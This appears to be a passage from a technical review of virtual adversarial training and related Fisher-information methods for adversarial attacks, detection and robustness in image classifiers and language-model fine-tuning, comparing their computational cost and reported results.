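The slow part of the C by C method is computing the gradients, since each needs its own backward run. C − 1 runs are enough, because the last gradient can be computed from the others. The table gives the estimated work of the search for one input, in units of one forward run. The estimates assume that a backward run that skips the weight gradients takes one unit, and that forward-mode differentiation adds one unit to the clean run. The rest of a supervised VAT update takes about six units in every case.

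| Classes | One power iteration, finite differences | One power iteration, exact product | C by C method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 199 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 99,999 |

With ten classes, the C by C method is practical, but it takes about as much work as four power iterations. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues got no lower error from four iterations than from one, so an exact eigenvector probably wouldn't improve accuracy there either. With 200 classes, a whole update using the C by C method takes about 25 times as much computation as VAT's.

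The last row represents a language model that chooses the next word, or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 100,000. M would have 10 billion entries and take up 40 GB in single precision for each prediction. The limit of C − 1 on the rank of F may have no effect, because ten words represented by 4,096 numbers each give I = 40,960, which is less than C. Power iteration remains practical because it needs only one vector of 100,000 numbers at the output.

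Solving the eigenproblem is fast unless the number of classes, C, is large. Zhang and colleagues timed it on random matrices with 100,000 input values, excluding the time to compute class gradients. Solving it directly took 0.0016 seconds for 10 classes, 0.26 seconds for 1,000 and 30 seconds for 10,000. Power iteration took 1.35 seconds for 10,000 classes.

They also tried estimating the curvature by taking the largest value among 1,000 random directions in the C-dimensional space. This was slightly faster with many classes, but the error was about 14% with 10 classes and 74% with 1,000. The estimate was inaccurate for the same reason that random perturbations rarely find the worst direction in an image.

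### Attacks and defences in 2018 and 2019

*Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (2018) proposed using the dominant eigenvector of a Fisher information matrix to generate adversarial examples. Later that year, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues developed a practical version, the one-step spectral attack (OSSA), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. They remark that their matrix differs from the one in the 2015 VAT paper, but by the identity above it equals VAT's Hessian. OSSA differs from VAT mainly in using the true label to choose the sign, reversing the perturbation if it does not increase the loss.

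Zhao and colleagues compute Fd as Σ pₖ (∇ln pₖ · d) ∇ln pₖ, which avoids building F but still requires the gradient for every class. On CIFAR-10, power iteration took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 seconds for a full eigendecomposition. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the full eigendecomposition was impossible and power iteration took 47.79 seconds.

Drawing about 200 classes at random according to their probabilities, instead of using all 1,000, cut this to 3.15 seconds. They found no loss of effectiveness. The speedup is more than fivefold, perhaps because a confident network assigns most of its probability to a few classes, so many draws repeat.

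As an attack, the eigenvector was only slightly better than the labelled one-gradient method with a Euclidean limit. The average perturbation needed to fool the network fell from 2.11 to 1.80 on MNIST, from 1.11 to 1.06 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.48 to 0.47 on ImageNet. An approximation by Zhang and colleagues suggests why. When a network gives nearly all the probability to one class and most of the rest to another, F is close to its two-class form, and the gradient for the true label points almost along the eigenvector.

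Zhao and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples. They trained a classifier on the 20 largest eigenvalues at each input and measured how often it ranked an adversarial example above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. It beat the combination of two earlier detection methods in nine of ten comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST examples made with the one-gradient method, it scored 96.11%, against 82.43% for the combination.

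Both datasets have ten classes, so at least 11 of those 20 eigenvalues must be zero apart from rounding, and at most nine carried useful information. The attacks tested were also not designed to keep the eigenvalues small, which an attacker who knew about the detector could try to do.

*Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) describes a detector based on a different matrix, computed from derivatives with respect to the network's weights. The detector scored between 92% and 94% on MNIST, but the matrix's eigenvectors are changes to the weights, so VAT can't use them as input perturbations.

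The obvious defence is to penalise the largest eigenvalue, λ1, during training. *Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components* (2019) linked a network's sensitivity at an input to this eigenvalue and proposed training that constrains the Fisher information. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out to penalise λ1 but replaced it with a much simpler quantity.

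They started from F = PᵀGP, where P is the Jacobian of the probabilities and G has 1/pₖ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then dropped P and replaced the largest eigenvalue of G with its trace. This gives the penalty

Σ 1/pₖ.

The penalty of Shen and colleagues takes almost no computation, but it no longer contains any derivative with respect to the input. It only discourages confident outputs, and it can move in the opposite direction to λ1. In the logistic example, changing p from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces λ1 from 6.25 to 2.25 but raises the penalty from 4 to 11.1.

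Their defence nevertheless had some effect. On MNIST, OSSA with perturbations of length 6 fooled the network on fewer than 10% of images, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.8%. Other one-step attacks of the same length fooled a similarly trained network on more than 60%. In a separate test of nine attacks, the perturbations needed to fool the network became about 1.2 to 1.7 times as large. Shen and colleagues compare their penalty to label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain targets. That explains these results better than a reduction in λ1, which the penalty doesn't measure.

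### Measuring robustness with λ1

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed averaging λ1 over a set of images to measure robustness without relying on a particular attack. For small perturbations, VAT's penalty is proportional to this average.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack reduced a ResNet-18's average λ1 from 2.38 to 0.82 and the attack's success rate from 93.64% to 29.60%. The table compares four networks trained this way. The attack columns give the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after each attack.

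| Network | Average λ1 | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG-16 has the lowest λ1 and was the hardest to attack. But the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, has a lower λ1 than ResNet-18, yet both attacks fooled it more often. Comparing λ1 between datasets is even less reliable. For ResNet-18, the average λ1 was 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on medical images, but the CW attack succeeded on 95.24% of the ImageNet images and only 37.08% of the medical ones.

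One reason is that λ1 depends on confidence as well as on the steepness of the logits. Zhang and colleagues derive the bound

λ1 ≤ 2 max pₖ(1 − pₖ) ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector. A network can therefore have a small λ1 just because it is nearly certain.

Suppose the logistic classifier with w = (3, 4) gives p = 0.9. Tripling its logits changes w to (9, 12) and p to 0.9986. The eigenvalue falls from 2.25 to 0.31, which makes the classifier look seven times less sensitive. But the boundary is still 0.44 away from the input, so an attacker needs the same perturbation to change the decision. VAT can reveal the problem if ε is greater than 0.44, because its perturbation then crosses the boundary, where tripling the logits makes the divergence larger.

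The measure is also slow to compute. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it took 3.2 times as long as a 20-step PGD attack, which is plausible because it needs 100 class gradients per image. For networks whose gradients are unavailable, Zhang and colleagues offer a version that estimates slopes from small changes in the output along random input directions. It gave 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.73 for the version with gradients. The two versions are not on the same scale because random directions miss most of λ1 in a space with so many dimensions.

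### Training on the eigenvector: SCP

Five months later, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, used the C by C method to train networks. They object that a perturbation can raise the loss on the true label without changing which class the network prefers. Their method, SCP, instead looks for the perturbation that changes the whole list of probabilities most. For each labelled image, it works as follows:

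1. Compute the probabilities and the C gradients ∇ln pₖ.
2. Build M, find its dominant eigenvector and convert it into the eigenvector v of F.
3. Change every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of v, giving x + ε sign(v), with ε = 8/255.
4. Train on the ordinary labelled loss for both the clean and the perturbed image.

SCP has the same aim as VAT when it searches for a direction, but it trains on true labels, so it can't use unlabelled images. It has no penalty on the divergence between the two outputs, and it takes the sign of v, which changes the direction. When no pixel may change by more than ε, sign(v) maximises the quadratic form if F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, but with more than two classes this is only an approximation.

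The printed algorithm has no rule for choosing between v and −v. Either sign gives a positive penalty in VAT, but SCP's labelled loss can fall if the sign is wrong. In the logistic example with p = 0.9 for the correct class, changing both inputs by 0.1 with the right sign raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.202. The wrong sign lowers it to 0.054, which makes the perturbed image easier to classify than the original. The check that Zhao and colleagues used in OSSA would prevent this and would take one or two extra forward runs.

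Wei and colleagues compared SCP with several labelled defences, including TRADES, which adds a KL penalty to the labelled loss. They also tested a second method of their own, SPP, which does not use F. It takes repeated gradient steps to increase the sum of the labelled loss and the KL divergence. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Clean images | AutoAttack | CW | Median λ1 |
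|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87 | 62.37 | 46.20 | 0.1438 |
| TRADES | 80.72 | 64.93 | 48.74 | 0.3011 |
| SPP | 81.90 | 70.15 | 60.33 | 0.1131 |
| SCP | 82.69 | 70.47 | 55.25 | 0.0287 |

SCP was 5.54 points more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack, and its median λ1 was less than a tenth as large, but the smaller eigenvalue probably doesn't explain the higher accuracy. SPP's median was four times SCP's, yet SPP was almost as accurate as SCP under AutoAttack and five points more accurate under CW. PGD's median was half that of TRADES, and PGD was less accurate under both attacks. SCP's low eigenvalues may also partly reflect more confident outputs.

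The AutoAttack test was fairly mild compared with the training. It limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, while changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The accuracies therefore can't be compared with results for attacks that may change every pixel by 8/255.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SCP did worse than SPP on clean images and under AutoAttack with all three ResNets. With ResNet-18, SCP's accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.20%, compared with 24.30% for SPP. Wei and colleagues suggest that having many classes makes the estimate of F noisier. This is hard to accept, because SCP computes F from all 200 class gradients rather than from a sample. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the networks had not learned the dataset well and that SPP's repeated steps are more reliable than SCP's single one.

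All the defences Wei and colleagues tested also did much worse on a vision transformer than on the convolutional networks. The size of the transformer's input gradients varied more from batch to batch (a relative variation of 0.345, against 0.247 for ResNet-18), and the dominant eigenvector was less stable. They also attribute the gap to the small dataset, since transformers trained from scratch usually need more images.

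The paper gives no running times, and its appendix contains only proofs. Its analysis of the computation includes building and solving the C by C problem but leaves out the backward runs that supply the gradients. In the same units as before, an SCP update takes about 16 units per image on CIFAR-10 and 206 on Tiny-ImageNet, while ordinary training takes 3. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps would take about 23 on either dataset, so SCP needs less computation with 10 classes but about nine times as much with 200.

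## Cheaper ways to choose the perturbation

VAT's search adds one pass to each update. The exact methods based on the Fisher information matrix take slightly less work than that with two classes, but save nothing with more than two. Other researchers changed the search or left it out, which usually also changes what the penalty measures.

### Gradient ascent from a random start

Gradient ascent, which most adversarial attacks use, can replace power iteration. The gradient of the divergence D is zero at x, so the ascent starts from a small random perturbation r. Each step adds τ∇D(r) to r, where τ is the step size, and scales the result down to length ε if it is longer.

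For a small r, ∇D(r) is approximately Hr, so the step turns r into

r + τHr.

One step of gradient ascent multiplies the component of r along each eigenvector uᵢ by 1 + τλᵢ, whereas power iteration multiplies it by λᵢ. When τ is large, the 1 hardly matters and the two methods give nearly the same direction. In the earlier example with 4 and 1 on the diagonal of H, the starting direction had a curvature of 1.6 and one power iteration raised it to 3.4. From the same starting direction, one step of gradient ascent raises the curvature to 1.86 with τ = 0.1, to 2.83 with τ = 1 and to 3.33 with τ = 10.

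The step size matters more when there are many inputs. Most of a random start then lies along eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, and gradient ascent leaves that part unchanged. With 3,072 inputs, the component along u₁ is typically only 1/55 of the total length, so it becomes as large as the unchanged part only when τλ₁ reaches about 55. Power iteration removes the unwanted part in a single multiplication.

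*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves a version of this limit for piecewise-linear networks. It measures the change in the output by the size of the difference between the clean and perturbed logits, and assumes that ε is small enough to keep x + r within one linear piece. As the step size goes to infinity, projected gradient ascent then becomes power iteration with the Jacobian J, and adversarial training becomes a penalty on the largest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation. The theorem doesn't cover the KL divergence, but the expansion above leads to the same conclusion when r is small.

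They also tested a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. Perturbations found by ten steps of ascent pointed largely along the dominant eigenvectors of JᵀJ. After adversarial training, J stayed roughly constant over the whole range of perturbations used in training, so the theory was a good approximation well beyond a single linear region of the network.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used gradient ascent to fine-tune language models, which means training a network that has already learned from a large body of text on a smaller labelled dataset. Their penalty is

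max [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) + KL(p(x + r) ‖ p(x))],

where x holds the word embeddings and every entry of r must lie between −ε and ε. Both divergences have the same Hessian at r = 0, so adding them doubles the quadratic term without changing which direction is worst.

SMART's search starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ and takes one step. It rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 10⁻³, adds it to the noise and clips every entry to between −ε and ε, where ε = 10⁻⁵. Because the step's largest entry is 100 times ε, any entry whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest ends at ε or −ε, almost regardless of where it started. SMART is therefore close to the large-step limit, and its search is nearly the same as VAT's with K = 1, except that it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Both take three passes.

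Roth and colleagues note that finding the perturbation that changes the logits most is an ordinary eigenvector problem when its Euclidean length is limited, but is NP-hard when each entry is limited, meaning that no known efficient algorithm solves every case. Repeated sign steps can get stuck. Suppose H has 5 in both diagonal entries and 3 in the other two, and the search starts at (1, −0.8). Multiplying by H gives (2.6, −1), whose signs are (1, −1), and further sign steps return the same vector. The quadratic term is 2 at (1, −1), compared with 8 at (1, 1). Ordinary power iteration continues from (2.6, −1) to (10, 2.8) and then (58.4, 44), which is already close to the direction of (1, 1).

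SMART's second component is a proximal term that discourages each update from moving the network's outputs far from those produced by a running average of its earlier weights. Jiang and colleagues tested the two components separately by fine-tuning the language model BERT on tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
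| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Both | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 |

On MNLI, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, most of the gain came from the smoothness penalty. On RTE, a similar task with only about 2,500 training examples, either component alone gave nearly all of the 7.7-point improvement. The large gain on RTE is therefore weak evidence for adversarial smoothing in particular. The experiment also didn't test random perturbations, so it can't show how much the search for the worst perturbation contributed.

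With RoBERTa, a larger model, SMART beat FreeLB, a form of adversarial training with labels, on six of eight tasks. On MNLI it scored 91.1%, against FreeLB's 90.6%. *BERTer* (2024), however, applied SMART's smoothness penalty to three language tasks and found that it improved accuracy only on paraphrase detection.

### The gradient of a pseudo-label

The gradient of D vanishes at x because the network's full output is the target. Replacing this target with a single pseudo-label, the class ŷ that the network considers most likely, leaves a gradient that is usually not zero:

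g = −∇ln p_ŷ, and r = ε g/‖g‖.

This is the one-gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues with ŷ in place of the true label, so it works on unlabelled data. The penalty at x + r can still be VAT's KL divergence. The search has no step ξ to choose and needs only one backward run, because VAT already runs the network on the clean input.

With two classes, g lies along the dominant eigenvector of H and also determines the sign of the perturbation. In the logistic example with w = (3, 4) and p = 0.9, g is −0.1w, which points towards the boundary. The divergence is larger in this direction than in the opposite one. VAT's random start leads to the opposite direction about half the time, so the pseudo-label gradient gives a larger divergence on average in this two-class model. It also takes less computation.

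With more classes, the two directions generally differ. Let dₖ be the gradient of the difference between the logits of class k and class ŷ. Summing over every class except ŷ,

g = Σ pₖ dₖ, and H = Σ pₖ dₖdₖᵀ − ggᵀ.

Suppose the two minor classes each have a probability of 0.01, and their logit differences have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Then g is (0.02, 0.01), and

H = [[0.0396, −0.0002], [−0.0002, 0.0099]].

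The dominant eigenvector lies almost exactly along the first input, and g is about 27 degrees away from it. The curvature along g is 0.0335, about 85% of the maximum, because both gradients contribute to a step in roughly the right direction.

The loss in curvature can be much larger when two minor classes lie on opposite sides of the input. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 1), their large first entries cancel in g, which becomes (0, 0.01). They don't cancel in H, because an outer product is the same for dₖ and −dₖ. The curvature along g is 0.0099, which is 12% of the maximum of 0.0853. If the gradients were exact opposites, g would be zero and give no direction.

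Such cases may be uncommon in image classifiers. When Zhao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks, perturbations along the labelled gradient had to be only slightly longer than those along the eigenvector to fool the network. The pseudo-label of a correctly classified image is its true label, so for these images the result also applies to the pseudo-label gradient. But Roth and colleagues argue that a single input gradient is generally too rough an approximation of the dominant direction to protect a network against attacks with many steps.

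### Random noise

Leaving out the search altogether gives RPT, which did worse than VAT in all six of the image comparisons by Miyato and colleagues. In language-model fine-tuning, random noise did much better. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, proposed R3F, which keeps SMART's two-way divergence but evaluates it at x + z, where z is random noise with a standard deviation or range of σ = 10⁻⁵. For small Gaussian noise, the penalty averages

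σ² trace(H),

so it limits the sum of the eigenvalues and gives no special weight to the largest.

Aghajanyan and colleagues count two forward runs and one backward run for R3F, or four units of work if a backward run counts as two forward runs. They give six units for one-step SMART and three for ordinary fine-tuning. The figures for R3F and SMART are probably too low. In R3F, the backward computation has to carry derivatives through both the clean run and the noisy run, which takes about as much work as two separate backward runs. On that basis, R3F takes two passes, each with one forward and one backward run, and SMART takes three. By either count, R3F takes a third less work than SMART.

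They compared the methods with RoBERTa on GLUE, using SMART's best scores from its own paper and the best of ten runs for R3F. Both methods scored 91.1% on MNLI and 92.4% on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. R3F was ahead by 0.1 points on SST-2, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and by 0.6 on CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar. The medians over ten runs were also close. R3F had 91.10% on MNLI against SMART's 90.85%, but 96.2% on SST-2 against 96.6%. These results support the claim that R3F matches SMART on these tasks with less computation, but not that it is better.

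Because R3F has no search, Aghajanyan and colleagues could also apply it to text generation, where extra passes take a lot of time. On Reddit posts, it raised the summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with human summaries, from 24.19 to 30.31. The gain on news articles was much smaller, from 44.16 to 44.38. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) cites R3F's advantage over SMART and FreeLB as the reason for using R3F alone as a baseline, but the differences between the three methods are too small to justify that choice.

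The noise in R3F is so weak that it may not explain the results. Even with a weight of 5, the largest tried on GLUE, the penalty averages 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × trace(H). The trace would have to reach two million before the penalty added 0.001 to the loss. Fine-tuning also used dropout at a rate of 0.1. If dropout switches off different units in the clean and noisy runs, it will make the two outputs differ far more than the noise does.

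The penalty would then mainly make the network less sensitive to dropout. The same could happen in SMART, whose perturbations are just as small, so the two methods would perform alike whichever direction they used. This explanation would also fit the earlier results on film reviews, where Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used much longer perturbations and VAT beat random directions. Repeating the comparison with the same units switched off in both runs would test it.

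### Penalties on derivatives

Training with the Jacobian and input-gradient penalties requires second derivatives, although the penalties seem simpler than VAT because they contain only first derivatives. An input-gradient penalty, for example, adds a multiple of ‖∇ℓ‖² to the training loss, where ℓ is the labelled loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the input. Differentiating this penalty with respect to the weights produces second derivatives of ℓ.

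Training with a penalty on the squared slope of a network's output with respect to its input requires second derivatives. For example, a network with a single input x and output θ₁θ₂x has slope θ₁θ₂, so the penalty is θ₁²θ₂². The derivative of the penalty with respect to θ₁ is 2θ₁θ₂ × θ₂, and the last factor is the second derivative of the output with respect to θ₁ and x. Double backpropagation computes such terms in a deep network. VAT's training needs only first derivatives, although its derivation starts from second derivatives.

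By the usual estimates, an input-gradient penalty takes about six units of computation, or two passes, including the labelled loss, compared with three passes for VAT. The six units are one for the forward run, one for the backward run to the input and about four for differentiating through both. The comparison may be less favourable in actual running time, because Dagréou and colleagues measured substantial time and memory use for comparable second-derivative products. A penalty on the full Jacobian also needs a backward run for each of the C outputs, which raises the total to about C + 1 passes.

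The input-gradient penalty also uses the gradient for only one class. In the logistic example, the squared gradient of ln p is 0.25 for the predicted class and 20.25 for the other. If the predicted class is correct, the penalty is 0.25, while λ1 is 2.25. Weighting the two squared gradients by the class probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, also gives 2.25. In general, this weighted average equals trace(H), the quantity that small random noise penalises.

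A finite difference avoids double backpropagation here too. For a unit vector v and a small ε, the length of Jv is approximately ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖/ε, where f gives the logits. Roth and colleagues find v by power iteration and then penalise

½‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖².

This is essentially VAT with a squared distance between logits in place of the KL divergence, and it takes as much computation as adversarial training with the same number of search steps. They found it slightly more stable numerically than penalising the largest stretching factor directly. Unlike λ1, the squared distance doesn't shrink when a network becomes more confident. Tripling the logits in the logistic example lowers λ1 but multiplies the squared distance by nine.

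On CIFAR-10, this penalty reduced the stretching factors of the Jacobian about as much as adversarial training did. Penalizing each layer's weights separately had almost no effect on these factors, even though the researchers tuned all the methods to the same accuracy on clean images. This supports the earlier criticism of layer-wise penalties.

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) used VAT's search in the same way for generative adversarial networks. In the version Terjék studied, one network generates images and another, the critic, scores them. The scores of two images must not differ by more than the distance between the images. Earlier methods enforced this with a penalty on the critic's input gradient, which requires double backpropagation. Comparing the scores of two images directly had worked only on toy datasets. Terjék attributed this to the fact that randomly chosen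 pairs rarely come close to the worst violation.

Terjék used one VAT step to choose the second image, x + r, and penalised the critic f when

|f(x + r) − f(x)|/‖r‖

exceeded 1. Because the critic has a single output, one step already gives the direction of its gradient, up to sign. For a short r, the ratio is therefore close to the length of the gradient, and the method penalises nearly the same quantity as before without double backpropagation. Terjék expected a similar running time to the gradient penalties. The generated images scored better on CIFAR-10 than those of earlier methods that, like Terjék's, trained at a single resolution. In contrast to VAT, training worked best when derivatives also passed through the clean score f(x).

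*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) finds the sensitive directions without any input gradients, using a low-rank expansion of the network. It then penalises the network's response to perturbations of size ε along those directions. Like VAT, it relies on only a few directions having much effect on the output.

### Reusing gradients

Ordinary training already runs backpropagation through the whole network, and carrying the derivatives one step further, to the input, adds little work. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this to update the weights and the perturbation in the same pass. Their method trains on each batch m times in a row and repeats the following steps:

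1. Run the network on x + r and compute the labelled loss.
2. Backpropagate once to obtain the gradients for the weights and for the input.
3. Update the weights.
4. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to r, and cut each entry back to between −ε and ε.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes stays the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation from one batch is also the starting point for the next, although the images are different.

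The table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The third column is accuracy after a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training produced a network about as robust as seven-step PGD training did, in about a seventh of the time. Its drawbacks are that each perturbation comes from slightly outdated weights and that the network sees the same images several times in succession. Wong, Rice and Kolter point out that free training took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training with a faster schedule can finish in minutes.

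Free training needs labels, but its idea could carry over to VAT, and Terjék suggested using it to speed up the Lipschitz penalty. When VAT computes the weight gradient of the penalty at x + r, the same backpropagation can also compute ∇D(r). For a small r, this is approximately Hr, the result of another power iteration. VAT could save this gradient as the starting direction for the next update on the same image and skip the separate search, reducing its passes from three to about two. But the approximation is rough at the large values of ε that work best in practice.

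Batch normalisation could cause further trouble. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which uses adversarial images to improve ordinary accuracy, reports that simply reusing gradients made training unstable and sometimes produced invalid losses. The suspected cause is that the network normalised differently when generating the perturbations than when training on them. VAT's networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN also use batch normalisation, so reusing gradients there would require consistent normalisation in both steps.

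*SORA* also gets second-order information from ordinary gradients. One of its variants computes the gradient g of the labelled loss at x, then computes the gradient again a short step away in the direction sign(g). The second gradient is approximately g plus a small multiple of H_ℓ sign(g), where H_ℓ is the Hessian of the labelled loss, so how well it still aligns with sign(g) indicates how strongly the loss curves. VAT's search uses the same finite difference, but its first gradient is zero.

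### Interpolating between unlabelled inputs

Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, replaced the search with a second unlabelled image. Interpolation consistency training (ICT) mixes two images u and u′ with a random weight t between 0 and 1 and trains the network so that

p(tu + (1 − t)u′) ≈ t p′(u) + (1 − t) p′(u′).

Here p′ is the output of a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of earlier ones. If this copy gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for u and 0.1 for u′, the target at t = 0.75 is 0.7.

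Verma and colleagues argue that u′ provides a useful direction because two random images usually belong to different classes (90% of the time with ten equally common classes). Moving from u towards u′ is then likely to lead out of one cluster and through a gap towards another, whereas few random directions lead towards a boundary.

ICT needs no input gradient, but this saves only one of the six units of computation that VAT uses for each unlabelled input. VAT uses one unit for the clean output, two for the search and three for the penalty. ICT uses two to run the averaged network on both images and three for the penalty. Forming the pairs within a single batch would reduce ICT's total from five to four, because each output could then be used in two pairs.

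On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, ICT had a test error of 7.29%, while VAT had 11.36% with a similar network and augmentation. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, ICT had 3.89% and VAT had 5.42%, although VAT with entropy minimisation had 3.86%. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from using an averaged network to supply the targets. When the current network supplied them, ICT's error rose to 11.19%, close to VAT's. ICT also mixed pairs of labelled images and their labels, and without this its error was 8.23%. The comparison therefore favours the complete ICT method, but it doesn't show that interpolation chooses a better perturbation than VAT's search.

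The two penalties also measure different things. For two classes and a squared-error penalty without the averaged network, Verma and colleagues expanded the ICT penalty in powers of Δ = u′ − u. The first derivatives cancel, and the leading term is

¼t²(1 − t)² (Δᵀ∇²p Δ)²,

where ∇²p is the Hessian of the output probability itself. ICT thus penalises bending in the output, while VAT penalises its slope. If the probability rises steadily from 0 at u to 1 at u′, the ICT penalty is zero everywhere between them, but the VAT penalty is not.

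ICT can still move a boundary out of a cluster, because an output that changes abruptly between two nearby points must bend sharply. According to their analysis, this works best when the network is already confident about the unlabelled points, since high confidence tends to make the first derivatives small. An experiment on two-dimensional data agreed with this. A network with poor early predictions may therefore benefit less from ICT.

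### Replacing words

When applied to text, VAT and SMART perturb embeddings, and the result usually matches no real sentence. In *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, Park, Kim and Kang (2021) instead replaced a quarter of the tokens (words or parts of words). Their method, VAT-D, chooses the replacements that should change the network's output most.

The method needs the gradient of the divergence at the original text, but that gradient is zero, so Park and colleagues sharpen the target. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.988 and 0.012. The target then differs from the network's output, so the gradient is no longer zero. As T approaches zero, the sharpened target becomes a pseudo-label.

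Let e(a) be the embedding of token a, and gₘ the gradient of the sharpened divergence with respect to the embedding at position m. A separate language model first suggests the ten most plausible tokens for that position. VAT-D then replaces the original token b with the candidate a that maximises

(e(a) − e(b))·gₘ.

This is a first-order estimate of how much the replacement would raise the divergence. It can be quite inaccurate, because a replacement may be far from the original word in embedding space and VAT-D replaces many words at once. The language model keeps the candidates plausible in context, but the replacements may still change the text's meaning.

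The method helped most when there were very few labels. The table shows percentage accuracy with ten labelled texts per class, averaged over five runs. The third row shows the results of choosing at random from the same ten candidates that VAT-D uses.

| Training | AG News | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled loss only | 79.4 | 58.2 |
| VAT on embeddings | 82.3 | 62.4 |
| Random choice of candidates | 83.8 | 63.2 |
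| VAT-D | 86.2 | 65.3 |

Choosing the most damaging candidates instead of random ones added 2.4 and 2.1 points. Park and colleagues kept the other training details the same, so this is good evidence that the search itself helps. With 2,500 labels per class, the gain fell to 0.5 and 0.3 points. Random replacements also beat VAT applied to embeddings when labels were scarce, so for these texts the kind of perturbation mattered as well as its direction.

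They also compared VAT-D with SMART's published results on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead language models. After training on ANLI alone, VAT-D scored 57.9% and SMART 56.9%. With three more training datasets, the difference shrank to 0.3 points.

### Passes, labels and penalties compared

The table counts the passes per update, including one for the labelled loss. It assumes the labelled loss and the penalty use batches of the same size. As before, it leaves out VAT's forward run on the clean input. The figures for double backpropagation are estimates. The label column refers only to the penalty or perturbation, because all the methods except Terjék's normally also train with a labelled loss.

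| Method | Passes per update | Needs labels? | Quantity penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT, K = 1 | 3 | No | Divergence along the approximate dominant eigenvector of H |
| SMART, one step | 3 | No | Two-way divergence, with a limit on each entry of r |
| Pseudo-label gradient | 2, plus a backward run | No | Divergence along the gradient for the predicted class |
| RPT and R3F | 2 | No | Divergence in random directions, proportional to trace(H) on average for small noise |
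| Input-gradient penalty | About 2, with double backpropagation | Yes, or pseudo-labels | Squared gradient of the loss for one class |
| Full Jacobian penalty | About C + 1, with double backpropagation | No | Sum of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ |
| Finite-difference Jacobian penalty | K + 2 | No | Largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ |
| Free adversarial training | 1 | Yes | Labelled loss at a perturbed input |
| ICT | 2, plus two forward runs | No | Bending of the output between two inputs |
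| VAT-D | 2, plus a backward run and a run of the language model | No | Divergence after replacing tokens |

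## Whether local smoothness protects against deliberate attacks

VAT trains a network on perturbations that resemble an attacker's, but this can improve accuracy on ordinary test images without making the network hard to attack. To improve accuracy, the perturbations only have to push the decision boundary towards the gaps between clusters, which they can do even if the search misses the worst direction. The network may still be vulnerable in a direction the search missed, and an attacker needs only one perturbation that works.

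The usual measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack of limited size. An attack can miss a damaging perturbation, so the measured figure may be too high but never too low.

### The robustness test in the 2017 paper

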